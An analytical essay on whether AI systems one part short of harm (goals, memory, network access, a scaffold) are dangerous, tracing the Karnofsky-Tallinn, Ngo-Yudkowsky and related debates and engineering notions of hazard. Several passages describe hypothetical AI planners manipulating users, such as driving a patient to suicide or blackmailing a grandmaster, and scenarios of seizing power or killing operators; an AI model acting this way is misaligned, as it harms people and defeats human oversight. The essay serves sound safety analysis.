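# Is an AI system dangerous if it is one part short of being able to do harm?

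## The objection and where it came from

The missing-part objection is a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence. People who make it accept that an AI system may be very capable, but argue that it is not dangerous because it lacks something it would need to do harm, such as goals of its own, a memory, an internet connection, or a person who wants the harm done. They usually accept that somebody could supply the missing part later, but think the danger would begin only then.

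Suppose a program only prints plans. A user types in a goal, and the program works out which actions would achieve it, prints the best plan and stops. It has no bank account or network connection, but its plans are better than any human strategist's and cover whatever the user asks about, including how to seize power. In the spring of 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued by email over almost exactly this program. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched it in two lines of code, one to compute a prediction for a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, answered that such a system would be unstable, because somebody need only connect a "trivial 'master' program" that keeps querying the planner for which packets of data to send over the internet in order to, for example, strip the oxygen from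 the atmosphere.

A language model is the modern counterpart of that planner. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has tuned so that a computer can turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It does nothing between calls. A scaffold is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, keeps notes, and calls the model again with the results. A scaffold can turn a model into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a tool AI only answers or computes when asked. In these terms, Tallinn's master program was a crude scaffold. Some developers release open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and modify, and anyone who has the file can also write a scaffold for it.

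### The argument and three ways to read it

Call the AI system as it stands the base system, and call whatever it would need for the harm in question the missing part, or X. The objection then runs:

1. The base system cannot do the harm as it stands.
2. It could do the harm with X.
3. Only a thing that can do harm as it stands deserves to be called dangerous.
4. So the base system is not dangerous.

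The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises (1) and (2) are factual claims that are true of some systems and false of others, so each system has to be checked. Premise (3) is a rule about how to use the word "dangerous", and the argument depends mostly on it. Under that rule, no system that is one step short of harm counts as dangerous, however small the step. This is a strange rule, and Karnofsky, who did more than anyone to argue for tool AI, did not adopt it. In the emails he agreed that the printing planner would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

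Part of the objection's appeal, I suspect most readers will find, comes from its vagueness.

The claim "It has no goals, so it isn't dangerous" can be about time, the source of the danger, or control, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

The objection can be read as a claim about time, meaning that the system cannot do harm yet. That is often true, but a person can accept it and still worry a great deal. A planner with no network connection cannot hurt anybody this afternoon, but it could be given a connection by next month.

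If the objection is a claim about where the danger comes from, it means that the danger lies in X, the missing part. But X usually can't do harm on its own either. Tallinn's master program, for example, is a loop that forwards whatever packets it receives, and when connected to a poor planner it forwards junk. If only what can do harm as it stands is dangerous, then neither the planner nor the loop is dangerous, and the catastrophe they cause together has no source. When a harm needs two things together, there may be no good answer to which one contains it. We can still ask which was harder to get, and in this example it is plainly the planner.

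The control reading is a prediction that people can withhold X or won't bother to add it. Karnofsky relied on this reading when he wrote to Tallinn that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he thought "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Unlike the claim about time, a claim about control can be false from the day of release. A developer who publishes open weights without a scaffold can truthfully say that the file does not act on its own, but cannot promise that nobody will write a scaffold for it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers is in a better position to make that promise, but it still has to follow through.

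The opposite mistake is to say that anything to which X could be added is already dangerous. A spreadsheet connected to a superhuman planner might be deadly, but that is no reason to fear spreadsheets. If X can be as large as we like, everything is one part away from disaster. Tallinn's argument avoids this mistake because it depends on the word "trivial". The planner is a concern because so little is left to add. Both the objection and the opposite claim leave out the distance to harm, meaning the time, money, skill and access needed to turn the base system into one that can do the harm.

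### What is usually missing

The candidates for X are a mixed group, and some are much harder to supply than others.

- Goals. The printing planner works towards whatever aim the user types in and has none of its own.
- Memory. Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, discussed in 2021 an imagined agent that runs experiments well for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month.
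- Long-range planning. A chess engine looks some moves ahead within one game. Even an infinitely strong one, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, would have no idea how to drive a car.
- Knowledge. A chemistry assistant might reason well about reactions and still not know how to make a particular poison, because its developer kept the relevant papers out of its training.
- Access to networks or machines. A program that can work out exactly which packets to send does nothing to the outside world while no cable connects it.
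- A human who wants the harm. Karnofsky told Tallinn that the planner would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks and balances, and dangerous with a greedy or malicious one.

The last item differs from the others because nobody has to engineer it. Karnofsky worried about it more than about the master program, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "just a tool". If a tool answers anyone's questions, the wrong person can supply its missing part just by using it.

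Adding a part is also different from removing a safeguard. A chatbot that knows how to make a poison but has been trained to refuse such questions lacks nothing on this list except, perhaps, a willing human. If a user trains the refusals away, the chatbot gains no new knowledge. The missing-part objection applies to systems that lack something, so it is no reason to think that a system is safe when it is only restrained.

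Karnofsky and Tallinn ran into the distinction between a missing part and a safeguard early. Tallinn first supposed that a powerful question-answering system would refrain from improving itself only because "protective mechanisms" stopped it. Karnofsky asked why it would need any, since a program that computes and prints has no drive to restrain. Tallinn accepted the correction and reworded the scenario to cover both a system without a drive and a system with protective mechanisms, but objected that connecting the master program would be easy in either case. So the distinction matters for what happens inside the system, but possibly matters less for how close the system is to harm. Some cases also fit both descriptions. A network block around a model is a missing part if one thinks of access as something the model never had, and a safeguard if one thinks of the block as something somebody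 built.

### From tool AI to AI services

Karnofsky made the argument public the following year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute warned of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people in every relevant way. It pictured a machine that pursues a goal of its own, so that avoiding disaster depends on giving it the right goal. Karnofsky objected that the institute had simply assumed an AGI would be an agent of this kind.

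Karnofsky's example of the alternative, a tool, was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing when the user follows its route, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive them. Karnofsky then wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and the other options that scored well, whereas the agent executes A.

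If the calculation is a separate step, programmers can leave out the instruction to execute, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. But the tool and the agent share that first step, which contains all the intelligence, so a stronger case for separating calculation from action also means that a smaller part separates a tool from an agent.

Karnofsky gave odds of more than 90% that an all-powerful agent would end in disaster, even if its makers had done their best to give it a good goal. He thought an AGI in tool mode would be far safer and could help work out how to build anything more ambitious. He also insisted that such a tool is not an agent "trapped" in a box, because it doesn't want anything. He answered the worry that a tool must act to gather data by saying that it could take its data as given and recommend collecting more. He answered the worry that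 people would build agents anyway, to win a race for power, by saying that the remedy was security against reckless people, and that better theories of machine goals would not stop them. He thereby more or less conceded that the tool's design will not keep the missing part from being added, and that somebody has to do so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the same year. A later retrospective, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), summarizes two of his points: tool AI is not trivial to build, and it is not obviously how AGI should or will arrive. Much of his full answer disputes premise (1), the claim that the system cannot do harm as it stands.

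Yudkowsky argued that "show the user a plan" sounds safe only until someone tries to turn the English into a working program. A planner needs a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search without trying every possible action, and a way to explain the result, and nobody had said how to build any of them. Explaining the result is hard because the full reason for a chess computer's pawn move, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as promised, and they must take the plan on trust or drop it. Designers might therefore program the planner to choose reports that leave users with accurate beliefs, but Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could still cause harm. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease,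 the planner reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, as the planner predicted. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, even though the program has only displayed text.

The example depends on a planner that picks its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do that. It is unclear whether a useful tool could avoid it, and Yudkowsky did not show that it couldn't. But he did show that leaving out the instruction to execute is not enough to establish premise (1), because a report affects the world when a person acts on it.

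He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He suggested that people notice some software precisely because it consults them. He added that AI engineers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in another Google Maps, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's remark about hooking up the car.

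Karnofsky later moved closer to his critics' view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), he included the risks of advanced AI among those issues. The longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives technical reasons. It seemed to him that an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Modern methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. AI researchers were not using the tool–agent argument themselves, which made him doubt its importance. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

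The most developed version of the idea came from K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that people picture advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single mind, including translation, engineering design, planning, and eventually the development of new services. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering and still only translate text. In this picture, agents are products that someone may order, and progress doesn't depend on them.

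Drexler added a point about incentives to the older argument. Anyone able to build a powerful self-improving agent could more easily use the same technology to provide services that do the same useful work, so the reasons to build the risky agent are "remarkably small". This supports the control reading, since people are more likely to leave a part out if they have no use for it. Drexler also addressed the problem of the manipulative report. A planner can rank options by how well they would turn out if the client chose them, without ranking its messages by how likely the client is to agree, although he allowed that competition might still favour systems that produce appealing messages.

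Drexler did not conclude that a world of services would be safe. He thought the services would make agents easier to build, and that so many people wanted to build AGI that it would happen unless somebody actively prevented it. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he listed bad actors among the risks of services that stay services. Unlike the simple form of the objection, his position treats services as a source of danger because of what people could do with them, even though it accepts that agents are separate and optional.

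Karnofsky's estimate of the incentives has held up less well than the rest. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued against him that agents would be worth more than tools. By 2023, a contributor to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could.

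## The planner that is one command away from acting

People can be eager to add the part that turns a tool into an agent and still find it hard to do. Tallinn had called that part trivial in 2011, when nobody had a planner to connect it to. On 8 September 2021, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky for several hours in a text chat over much the same point. Ngo tried, more carefully than Karnofsky had, to describe a system that only plans.

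Both assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that whoever first builds a very powerful AI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. His usual example is an AI that designs microscopic self-replicating machines to melt the specialised chips that AI runs on. The planner has to be good enough to make such an act possible, so the two were discussing plans that no human could have thought of. Much of Yudkowsky's case doesn't apply to a weaker planner.

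### A planner for situations that do not exist

In the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo began with something close to Karnofsky's printing planner. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans it showed people, and why it should matter that the plans passed through human hands first. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence that sends DNA strings for nanomachines straight to a synthesis laboratory and one that displays them on a screen for people to retype into an email.

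Ngo answered with the example of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. It doesn't choose what to recognise in order to bring about some result, so perhaps a planning system could choose its plans in the same way. Ngo was asking for a planner that was not "consequentialist", a word both of them used for any process that picks its outputs by where they lead, not for the moral theory. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. A plan is a path through time to some outcome, so anything that reliably outputs good plans must somehow have sorted paths by their outcomes. The sorting doesn't need a mind. He had earlier imagined a broken time machine that has no thoughts and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips, including outputs that kill the people who built it if killing them leads to more paperclips.

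Ngo then proposed a better example, a system that receives a goal and a description of a situation nobody is in, and outputs a plan for getting from that situation to the goal. The plan is still consequentialist, because it would reach the goal if somebody in that situation followed it. But the system isn't trying to achieve anything in its own situation, and Ngo thought this set it apart from an agent.

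Yudkowsky conceded that the proposal was coherent, that somebody could in principle build such a system, and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". His first reservation was that training might not produce the property Ngo wanted, because selecting for good plans in imaginary situations need not yield a system whose goals concern only those situations. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but it did not produce people whose explicit aim is to leave as many as possible. His second reservation was that a plan that would kill its operators or corrupt their minds in the imaginary case might do the same to the real operators who read it.

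Then he told Ngo to take that planner, change nothing inside it, and give it the actual world as its hypothetical situation. In his view, it is now the dangerous planner Ngo was trying to avoid, although it has gained no drives and still doesn't care about anything. He said the danger comes from the structure of planning, though people think it comes from caring about reality.

This is a strong reply, because the only part still missing is a true description of the world, which users would supply in ordinary use. A planner given only imaginary situations is of little use to someone with a real problem, and Ngo hoped that such systems would do real research.

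Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was moderating, objected on behalf of future readers that even a planner working on real problems only outputs descriptions of plans that would work if executed, whereas the frightening agent executes them. In the answer that people now quote, Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". A shell command is an instruction that a user types to a computer's operating system. This one would do the same job as Tallinn's master program, passing the planner's output to whatever can carry it out.

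Yudkowsky then said that the planner was "therefore also liable to be Big and Scary in many ways". This claim needs more support than the remark about the command, because a system can be one line away from danger and still be harmless until somebody types that line. He supported it with a comparison from an earlier session with Ngo. Suppose an AI only ever drives red cars. Its skill is still extremely close to the skill of driving blue ones. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody could in principle build a red-car driver that was helpless in a blue car, but he thought the first red-car driver that training produced would probably be able to drive both. This is a prediction about what training produces first, so evidence about trained systems could count against it.

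Ngo kept looking for a way to get plans from a system safely. He suggested that a plan might have one component that cooperates with the people who carry it out and another that works against them. Training could perhaps make the first much larger, so that the system spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill the operators is lethal. The share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. Ngo also suggested a system that could output only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky said he could build a very safe one himself, and wrote a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. He asked why, if a short plan would save the world, it had been so hard to think of. He thought the danger lies in how much the system has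 to understand and work out to arrive at the plan, even if the plan is short.

The disagreement continued by email that November, when Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, summarized the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky and asked both to check his summary. Yudkowsky would not accept even that leaving plans unexecuted might help a little. He wrote that if the plans are meant to be powerful enough in human hands to save the world, leaving them unexecuted is no significant improvement, and if they are too weak for that, the AI might as well be a rock. Shah disagreed. For a written plan to cause extinction, it has to be so complicated that the people who carry it out don't notice where it is heading, and writing such a plan takes more capability than an agent would need to cause extinction by acting directly. Shah therefore thought the missing part raises the level of ability at which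 disaster becomes possible, and he saw a real chance that this would be enough to get humanity as far as a pivotal act.

Ngo corrected Shah's summary of his position. Shah had said Ngo believed that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo thought that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow systems for things that could destroy the world. In the terms of the missing-part objection, even the planner's main defender rejected the control reading, which predicts that people won't add X, and defended a claim about how the system works inside.

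### Who types the line

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange a few months later and found the one-line remark easier to understand with a language model in mind. His example was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text predictor, that is infinitely good at predicting text. If it were given the opening of a paper that completely solves the problem of making AI safe, it would correctly write the rest. This looks like a pivotal act performed by a harmless tool. But if the opening described the world's present situation and introduced a list of the actions a malevolent superintelligence took in it, the predictor would write that list correctly too. It must therefore contain an accurate model of a malevolent agent, and it would become such an agent as soon as somebody connected that model to an output device.

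Alexander called the assumptions silly, and the argument depends heavily on them. A program that predicts text perfectly, in the ordinary sense, would continue the second opening with whatever a person would most likely have written there, which is probably a mediocre science-fiction story. It would continue the first with a paper that sounds right. To produce the true solution or the true list of actions, it would have to be accurate about facts that no human author knows. But anyone who hopes to get superhuman safety research out of a text predictor is relying on the same ability that would make the list of actions accurate.

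Alexander doubted that the extra line would ever be added. He thought this planner was less worrying than many imagined superintelligences because it isn't trying to add the line to its own code. He took Yudkowsky to fear that training might have the same effect by accident. Developers adjust an AI blindly towards whatever earns reward, so if acting on its internal model of an agent would earn more, enough training might lead it to do so. Alexander came away convinced that a question-answering AI could accidentally become an agent, but could not say whether the chance was 50% or 99%.

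Someone who types a shell command adds the missing part from outside and leaves the base system as it was, but an accident in training that connects the circuit changes the base system itself. The missing-part objection doesn't apply to the accident, because its first premise, that the base system lacks goals, is then false.

A 2022 story by a writer who uses the name Veedrac describes another route, which addresses Alexander's doubt more directly. The story's text model is very capable but has no goals, and its makers count on a set of deficiencies to keep it harmless. A user asks it how to get something done. A good answer to an ambitious request may well be a program, and the most capable component that program could use is the model itself. So the model proposes a script that calls the model, carries out its output, and repeats. Once the user runs the script, there is an agent, even though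 the model proposed the script only as a good answer to the question and had no goal of becoming one.

Veedrac argued from this that a system's power comes from its ability, and that agency only puts that power to use. One comparison in the discussion that followed was with a nuclear weapon, which is extremely good at one thing but is not an agent. The comparison supports Veedrac's separation of ability from agency, but it also supports the missing-part objection, because a bomb does nothing until a person sets it off. Veedrac called the model a test dummy and did not mean it as a realistic safe design. It was meant to be definite enough that people would have to say what they expected to happen.

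This scenario depends on the model being good, because a script that keeps calling a mediocre model gets mediocre steps. The user could also read the script before running it, which is a real safeguard while scripts are short and users are curious. But neither point supports the idea that reassured Alexander, that nothing in the planner pushes towards the extra line, because a helpful planner will suggest that line whenever it would help.

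Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, also places most of the ability in the model, but he is much less worried about it. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't claim that humans must stay in the loop. He thinks training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, so he expects such models to supply nearly all of the ability even inside agents. He calls the model an "intelligence forklift" that has no goals and can be used by many agents with opposed aims.

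Barak and Yudkowsky could agree that the base system already contains almost everything an agent needs. But in the 2021 debate, one group gets the planner and nobody else has anything to match it. With Barak's shared forklift, whoever gives the model a goal faces other people who have given the same model different goals, including the goal of stopping them. Whether that helps depends on the harm, since some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Barak's example was GPT-3.5, which got most of its ability from predicting text. It is less clear that a model has no goals of its own if it learned much of its skill by being rewarded for finishing tasks.

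### Plans that are never finished

The claim that a planner is one line away from being an agent is most convincing when the plan is complete. If the instructions cover everything that could happen, a trivial program can carry them out. Few plans are that complete, so the claim can be true of a perfect planner but misleading about any system that somebody has built.

In the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that in the limit of advanced ability, we can say little about how a system works and have to reason from the task. But he said he was talking about systems just good enough to make plans and do research that people can't. Soares doubted that Yudkowsky's argument was about the limit. Ngo later said that he had phrased the point badly, and meant that Yudkowsky had much more advanced systems in mind than Ngo himself did.

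A single shell command isn't enough when the plan can't be written out in full before acting. In chess, a full plan for beating a grandmaster would list a reply to every move the opponent might make, then a reply to every answer to that, and nobody could write it down. As one commenter pointed out in a later discussion of the debate, a usable plan is more like "push this pawn, look at the board, then ask for another plan". Most of the planning then happens during the action, so the single command has to become a loop that can record what happened, track what it was doing, and detect when something has gone wrong.

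Small errors add up in a loop. Suppose that each step succeeds 99% of the time, that failures are independent, and that one unrepaired failure ruins the plan. The chance of getting through 100 steps is then about 37%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is about one in 23,000. A planner that looks nearly perfect to people who read its plans one page at a time could still fail at most long tasks as an agent, and a longer shell command would not fix that. Ngo's imagined scientist, which works well for hours but loses track of the work after a week, fails in roughly this way.

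But Yudkowsky has an answer, the same one he gave about hypothetical situations. A planner that can handle any situation can handle one where the last step failed and it is told how things stand now, so recovering from failure takes another call to the planner but no new ability. If the planner is already good enough for this, adding the loop makes all of its unused skill usable at once, which people sometimes call a planning overhang. Otherwise, the system needs more of the ability it was supposed to have from the start.

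Limited memory might not keep a planner from acting either. Ngo expected that agents would lack long attention spans if their training never rewarded them. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model called Transformer-XL, which, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Although the two disagreed widely on theory, their expectations here were similar. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but would not have surprised Yudkowsky.

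Ngo also corrected Alexander's account of his view, which had described the planner as something that doesn't realise the universe exists. In comments that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 208*, Ngo said he preferred to think of a non-agentic AI as one that is very good at recognising patterns but lacks a well-developed motivational system. He also rejected the comparison with Drexler, who expects safety to come from modular systems, because Ngo expected a single, unified AI. On this account the missing part is motivation, which a user doesn't obviously supply by typing in a true description of the world. The user's goal may take its place, as it does for the printing planner. But a system given a goal by a user can stop when it finishes the answer, unlike one with its own motive, which has a reason to carry on.

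### Running the argument on chess

Soon after Alexander's review, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tried to explain Yudkowsky's point more plainly, through a lightly fictionalised conversation between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no agent involved. Most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because those help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values take far longer to specify than "get power".

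The last step is the claim that very few plans respect human values. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan does so only if it meets 30 independent conditions, and that half of all plans meet any given one. Then about one plan in a billion (2^30) meets them all. Someone who asks for a hundred plans, expecting to throw out the bad half, will probably have to throw out all hundred. This assumes they can tell which plans are bad, but training the system to output plans that look reasonable may just produce bad plans that look reasonable.

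Ngo replied in the comments by suggesting that every "cure cancer" in the post be replaced with another task from a list: win a chess game against a grandmaster, write a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solve the Riemann hypothesis, found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the United States, solve the alignment problem (the problem of making AI reliably do what people want), take over the galaxy. The wording of the argument works equally well for each. Yet the argument clearly fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without trying to take control of anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he granted that it held for the galaxy. Whether the argument holds must therefore depend on some feature of the task, and the post didn't say what that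 feature is or whether curing cancer has it.

Wentworth's argument counts all possible plans, but no real system picks from them at random. A chess program searches only legal moves, because its programmers could describe the whole space of moves and gave it nothing else. A model that has learned from human writing starts with the sort of plans that people write down. How far these limits hold as a task gets harder is an empirical question that counting plans can't settle.

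Some of the replies to Ngo defended the argument even for chess. One commenter imagined an oracle that gives whatever advice is most likely to win the game. Because its user might bungle a long sequence of moves, it advises the user to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster concludes that the user knows about an affair, and deliberately loses. Ngo answered that more agentic systems may well do better at every task on the list, but they aren't necessary for doing the task very well, so selecting for good performance need not produce them. He pointed out to another commenter that a highly intelligent agent is likely to do undesirable things when given almost any task, so we learn very little about the task from this. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be.

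One commenter suggested separating safe tasks from dangerous ones by how easy they are and how isolated they are from the real world. By that standard, chess and the Riemann hypothesis are safe, and building a billion-dollar company is not. Ngo liked the idea but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter supposed that a program could make a billion dollars just by trading shares well. But if the company has to sell a product against established competitors, the program must learn to outwit people, and a program that can do that is close to being able to outwit people in general. No one in the discussion offered a way to measure this.

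Ngo's positive case rests on comparative advantage. Evolution made humans good at building civilisations, and at mathematics only as a by-product, which is partly why machines beat people at chess so easily. An AI might be the opposite, superb at science but relatively poor at taking over the world. He said that agency means roughly being comparatively good at tasks like taking over the world. He admitted that this argument is no longer reassuring if a system becomes so capable that it could take over the world even though that is what it does worst.

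### The Riemann hypothesis, five years on

One item on Ngo's list, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Understanding AI* (November 2026) reported its release on 20 November in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

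Ngo had guessed that a system could do this without being a dangerous agent. That looks right so far, but it doesn't favour him over Yudkowsky, who had guessed much the same. In a September 2021 comment in Ngo and Yudkowsky's *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. Earlier that month he had told Ngo that a superhuman prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build if it was not an agent, though he allowed that he might be wrong. He said that if a theorem could save the world, he would switch to that plan at once. The proof counts against people who thought that any hard enough problem would push a system towards seizing resources. One of Ngo's critics had said almost exactly that, using the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

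Alpöge's own account gives some evidence of how far a human steered. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude was acting with much agency only if it was choosing what to try next by then, and it may just have been filling in a known outline faster than a mathematician could follow.

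The proof's length also hints at how the model ran, since no language model writes 17 million lines in a single reply. A person is unlikely to have done all of this by hand, so software probably called Claude many times, saved the results and passed them to the proof checker. If so, the work used a scaffold, and an agent, in the loose sense of the word, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But this was the sort of outer framework Yudkowsky had in mind in 2021, when he said that a theorem prover would need something around it to direct the search and that this part might not need to reflect on itself. A loop that tries a lemma, reads the error message and tries again pursues a goal inside a formal language, and it can do this without any view about the people outside.

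Claude is a general-purpose model, not the specialised mathematician that Yudkowsky and Ngo imagined. It also writes software, answers questions about chemistry and works as an agent when somebody sets it up to do so. Ngo hoped that the first AI to manage a hard intellectual task would not be very agentic, but Claude already had these other skills when it managed this one. A single success can't show whether it needed them. The order of events fits Yudkowsky's red and blue cars at least as well as it fits Ngo's comparative advantage.

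We also can't infer much about an AI that cures cancer from one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why science might be more dangerous than mathematics and came up with three differences. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Scientists make hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. They also usually have to design experiments, which means searching for actions by their physical consequences. All three features are present in curing cancer and absent from proving the Riemann hypothesis. An AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would fall somewhere between. Yudkowsky allowed that this would be less dangerous than active science, but he knew of no pivotal act that could be done with it alone.

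Researchers could test whether hard tasks need agents by giving the same model the same set of open problems in single calls, then in a loop, and then in a loop with a mathematician choosing the approach. If the single calls did nearly as well, that would support Ngo, at least for mathematics. If the model succeeded only in a loop, the loop would be a missing part that matters, but a competent programmer can write one in an afternoon.

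## What makes something potentially dangerous, and how near is near

Premise (3), that only a thing that can do harm as it stands deserves to be called dangerous, applies however small the gap is, even if it is only an afternoon's programming. People don't follow this rule in everyday life. An airline won't let a passenger carry an unloaded pistol into the cabin, although the pistol can't shoot anybody until someone loads it.

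The phrase "as it stands" is also stricter than most people who use it probably intend. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of a language model as a function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each token it might produce next. To get a sentence out of it, somebody has to add a program that cuts text into tokens and a procedure for picking the next token from the scores. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) gives the example of a trained system in cold storage, which can't chat with anyone until somebody loads it. Taken literally, premise (3) implies that no model stored on a disk is dangerous, whatever it could do once switched on. Anyone who relies on the premise must already be allowing a few additions, such as electricity, and needs some way to say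 which ones.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The probability depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Drain cleaner is a hazard wherever it is kept, but it carries little risk in a locked cupboard and much more on the floor beside a toddler.

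"It isn't dangerous" can therefore mean that the system is not a hazard, or that it is a hazard but the harm is unlikely or mild. A missing part doesn't support the first claim because, by premise (2), the system could do the harm with X, which makes it a potential source of harm. A missing part may well support the second claim, but only together with evidence about how likely X is to arrive, and the objection in its simple form includes none.

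Under the guide, suppliers should also consider what customers will add or change. This includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the supplier didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Few people in 2011 could have predicted what users would attach to a planner, but a company that releases a capable language model today can easily predict that users will run it in a loop, because people have been doing this with such models for years.

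The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in complicated systems such as aircraft and power stations, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Engineers don't count the wind that might carry it to a city as a hazard, because they can't control the wind, but they have to assume that it will blow toward the city. Similarly, a developer who publishes open weights can't control the scaffolds other people build around the model, and has to assume the worst about them. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers controls more of what gets connected to it, so those connections belong inside the system it has to make safe.

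The handbook also supports the objector. It tells analysts not to count as a hazard any state that the system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash in bad enough conditions, but nobody lists flight as a hazard, because then there would be no point in building aircraft. A planner's ability to plan is arguably like flight. The hazard would then be something more specific, such as its plans reaching a DNA laboratory before anyone has checked them. This approach is sensible for a project that everyone agrees is worth having, but it can't settle an argument with someone who thinks that nobody should build the planner, because that person doesn't accept that the job needs doing.

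### Four things that lack something

Philosophers have studied potential for much longer than engineers have. Their tests are easier to judge on specific cases, and the ones used here are an unloaded gun, a lump of uranium ore, a chess engine, and a planning model like Karnofsky's.

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that one thing is not potentially another "at any and every time". Building materials are potentially a house when nothing in them prevents it and nothing needs to be added, taken away or changed. Earth is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first become brass. Similarly, uranium ore is not yet potentially a bomb, because it must first be turned into something else several times. But by this test an unloaded gun is not potentially dangerous either, since somebody has to add a cartridge. Aristotle never meant this as a test of danger, and it is a poor one, because it gives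 the same answer for a gun that is two seconds from being loaded as for ore that is several years from being a bomb.

Aristotle's account works better when the missing thing is a person. Building materials are not incomplete just because they have no builder. Aristotle says that something produced by thought exists potentially if it would come about when the agent willed it and nothing external hindered it. On this account, a loaded gun in a drawer is potentially lethal even if nobody in the house wants to fire it. Likewise, a planner that would tell any user how to seize power isn't missing a part just because no user wants to know. So a malicious user is not a missing part in Aristotle's sense, though the objection can treat one that way. Tallinn's master program is harder to classify. It might be external, like the builder's tools, or a missing part, like timber that hasn't arrived.

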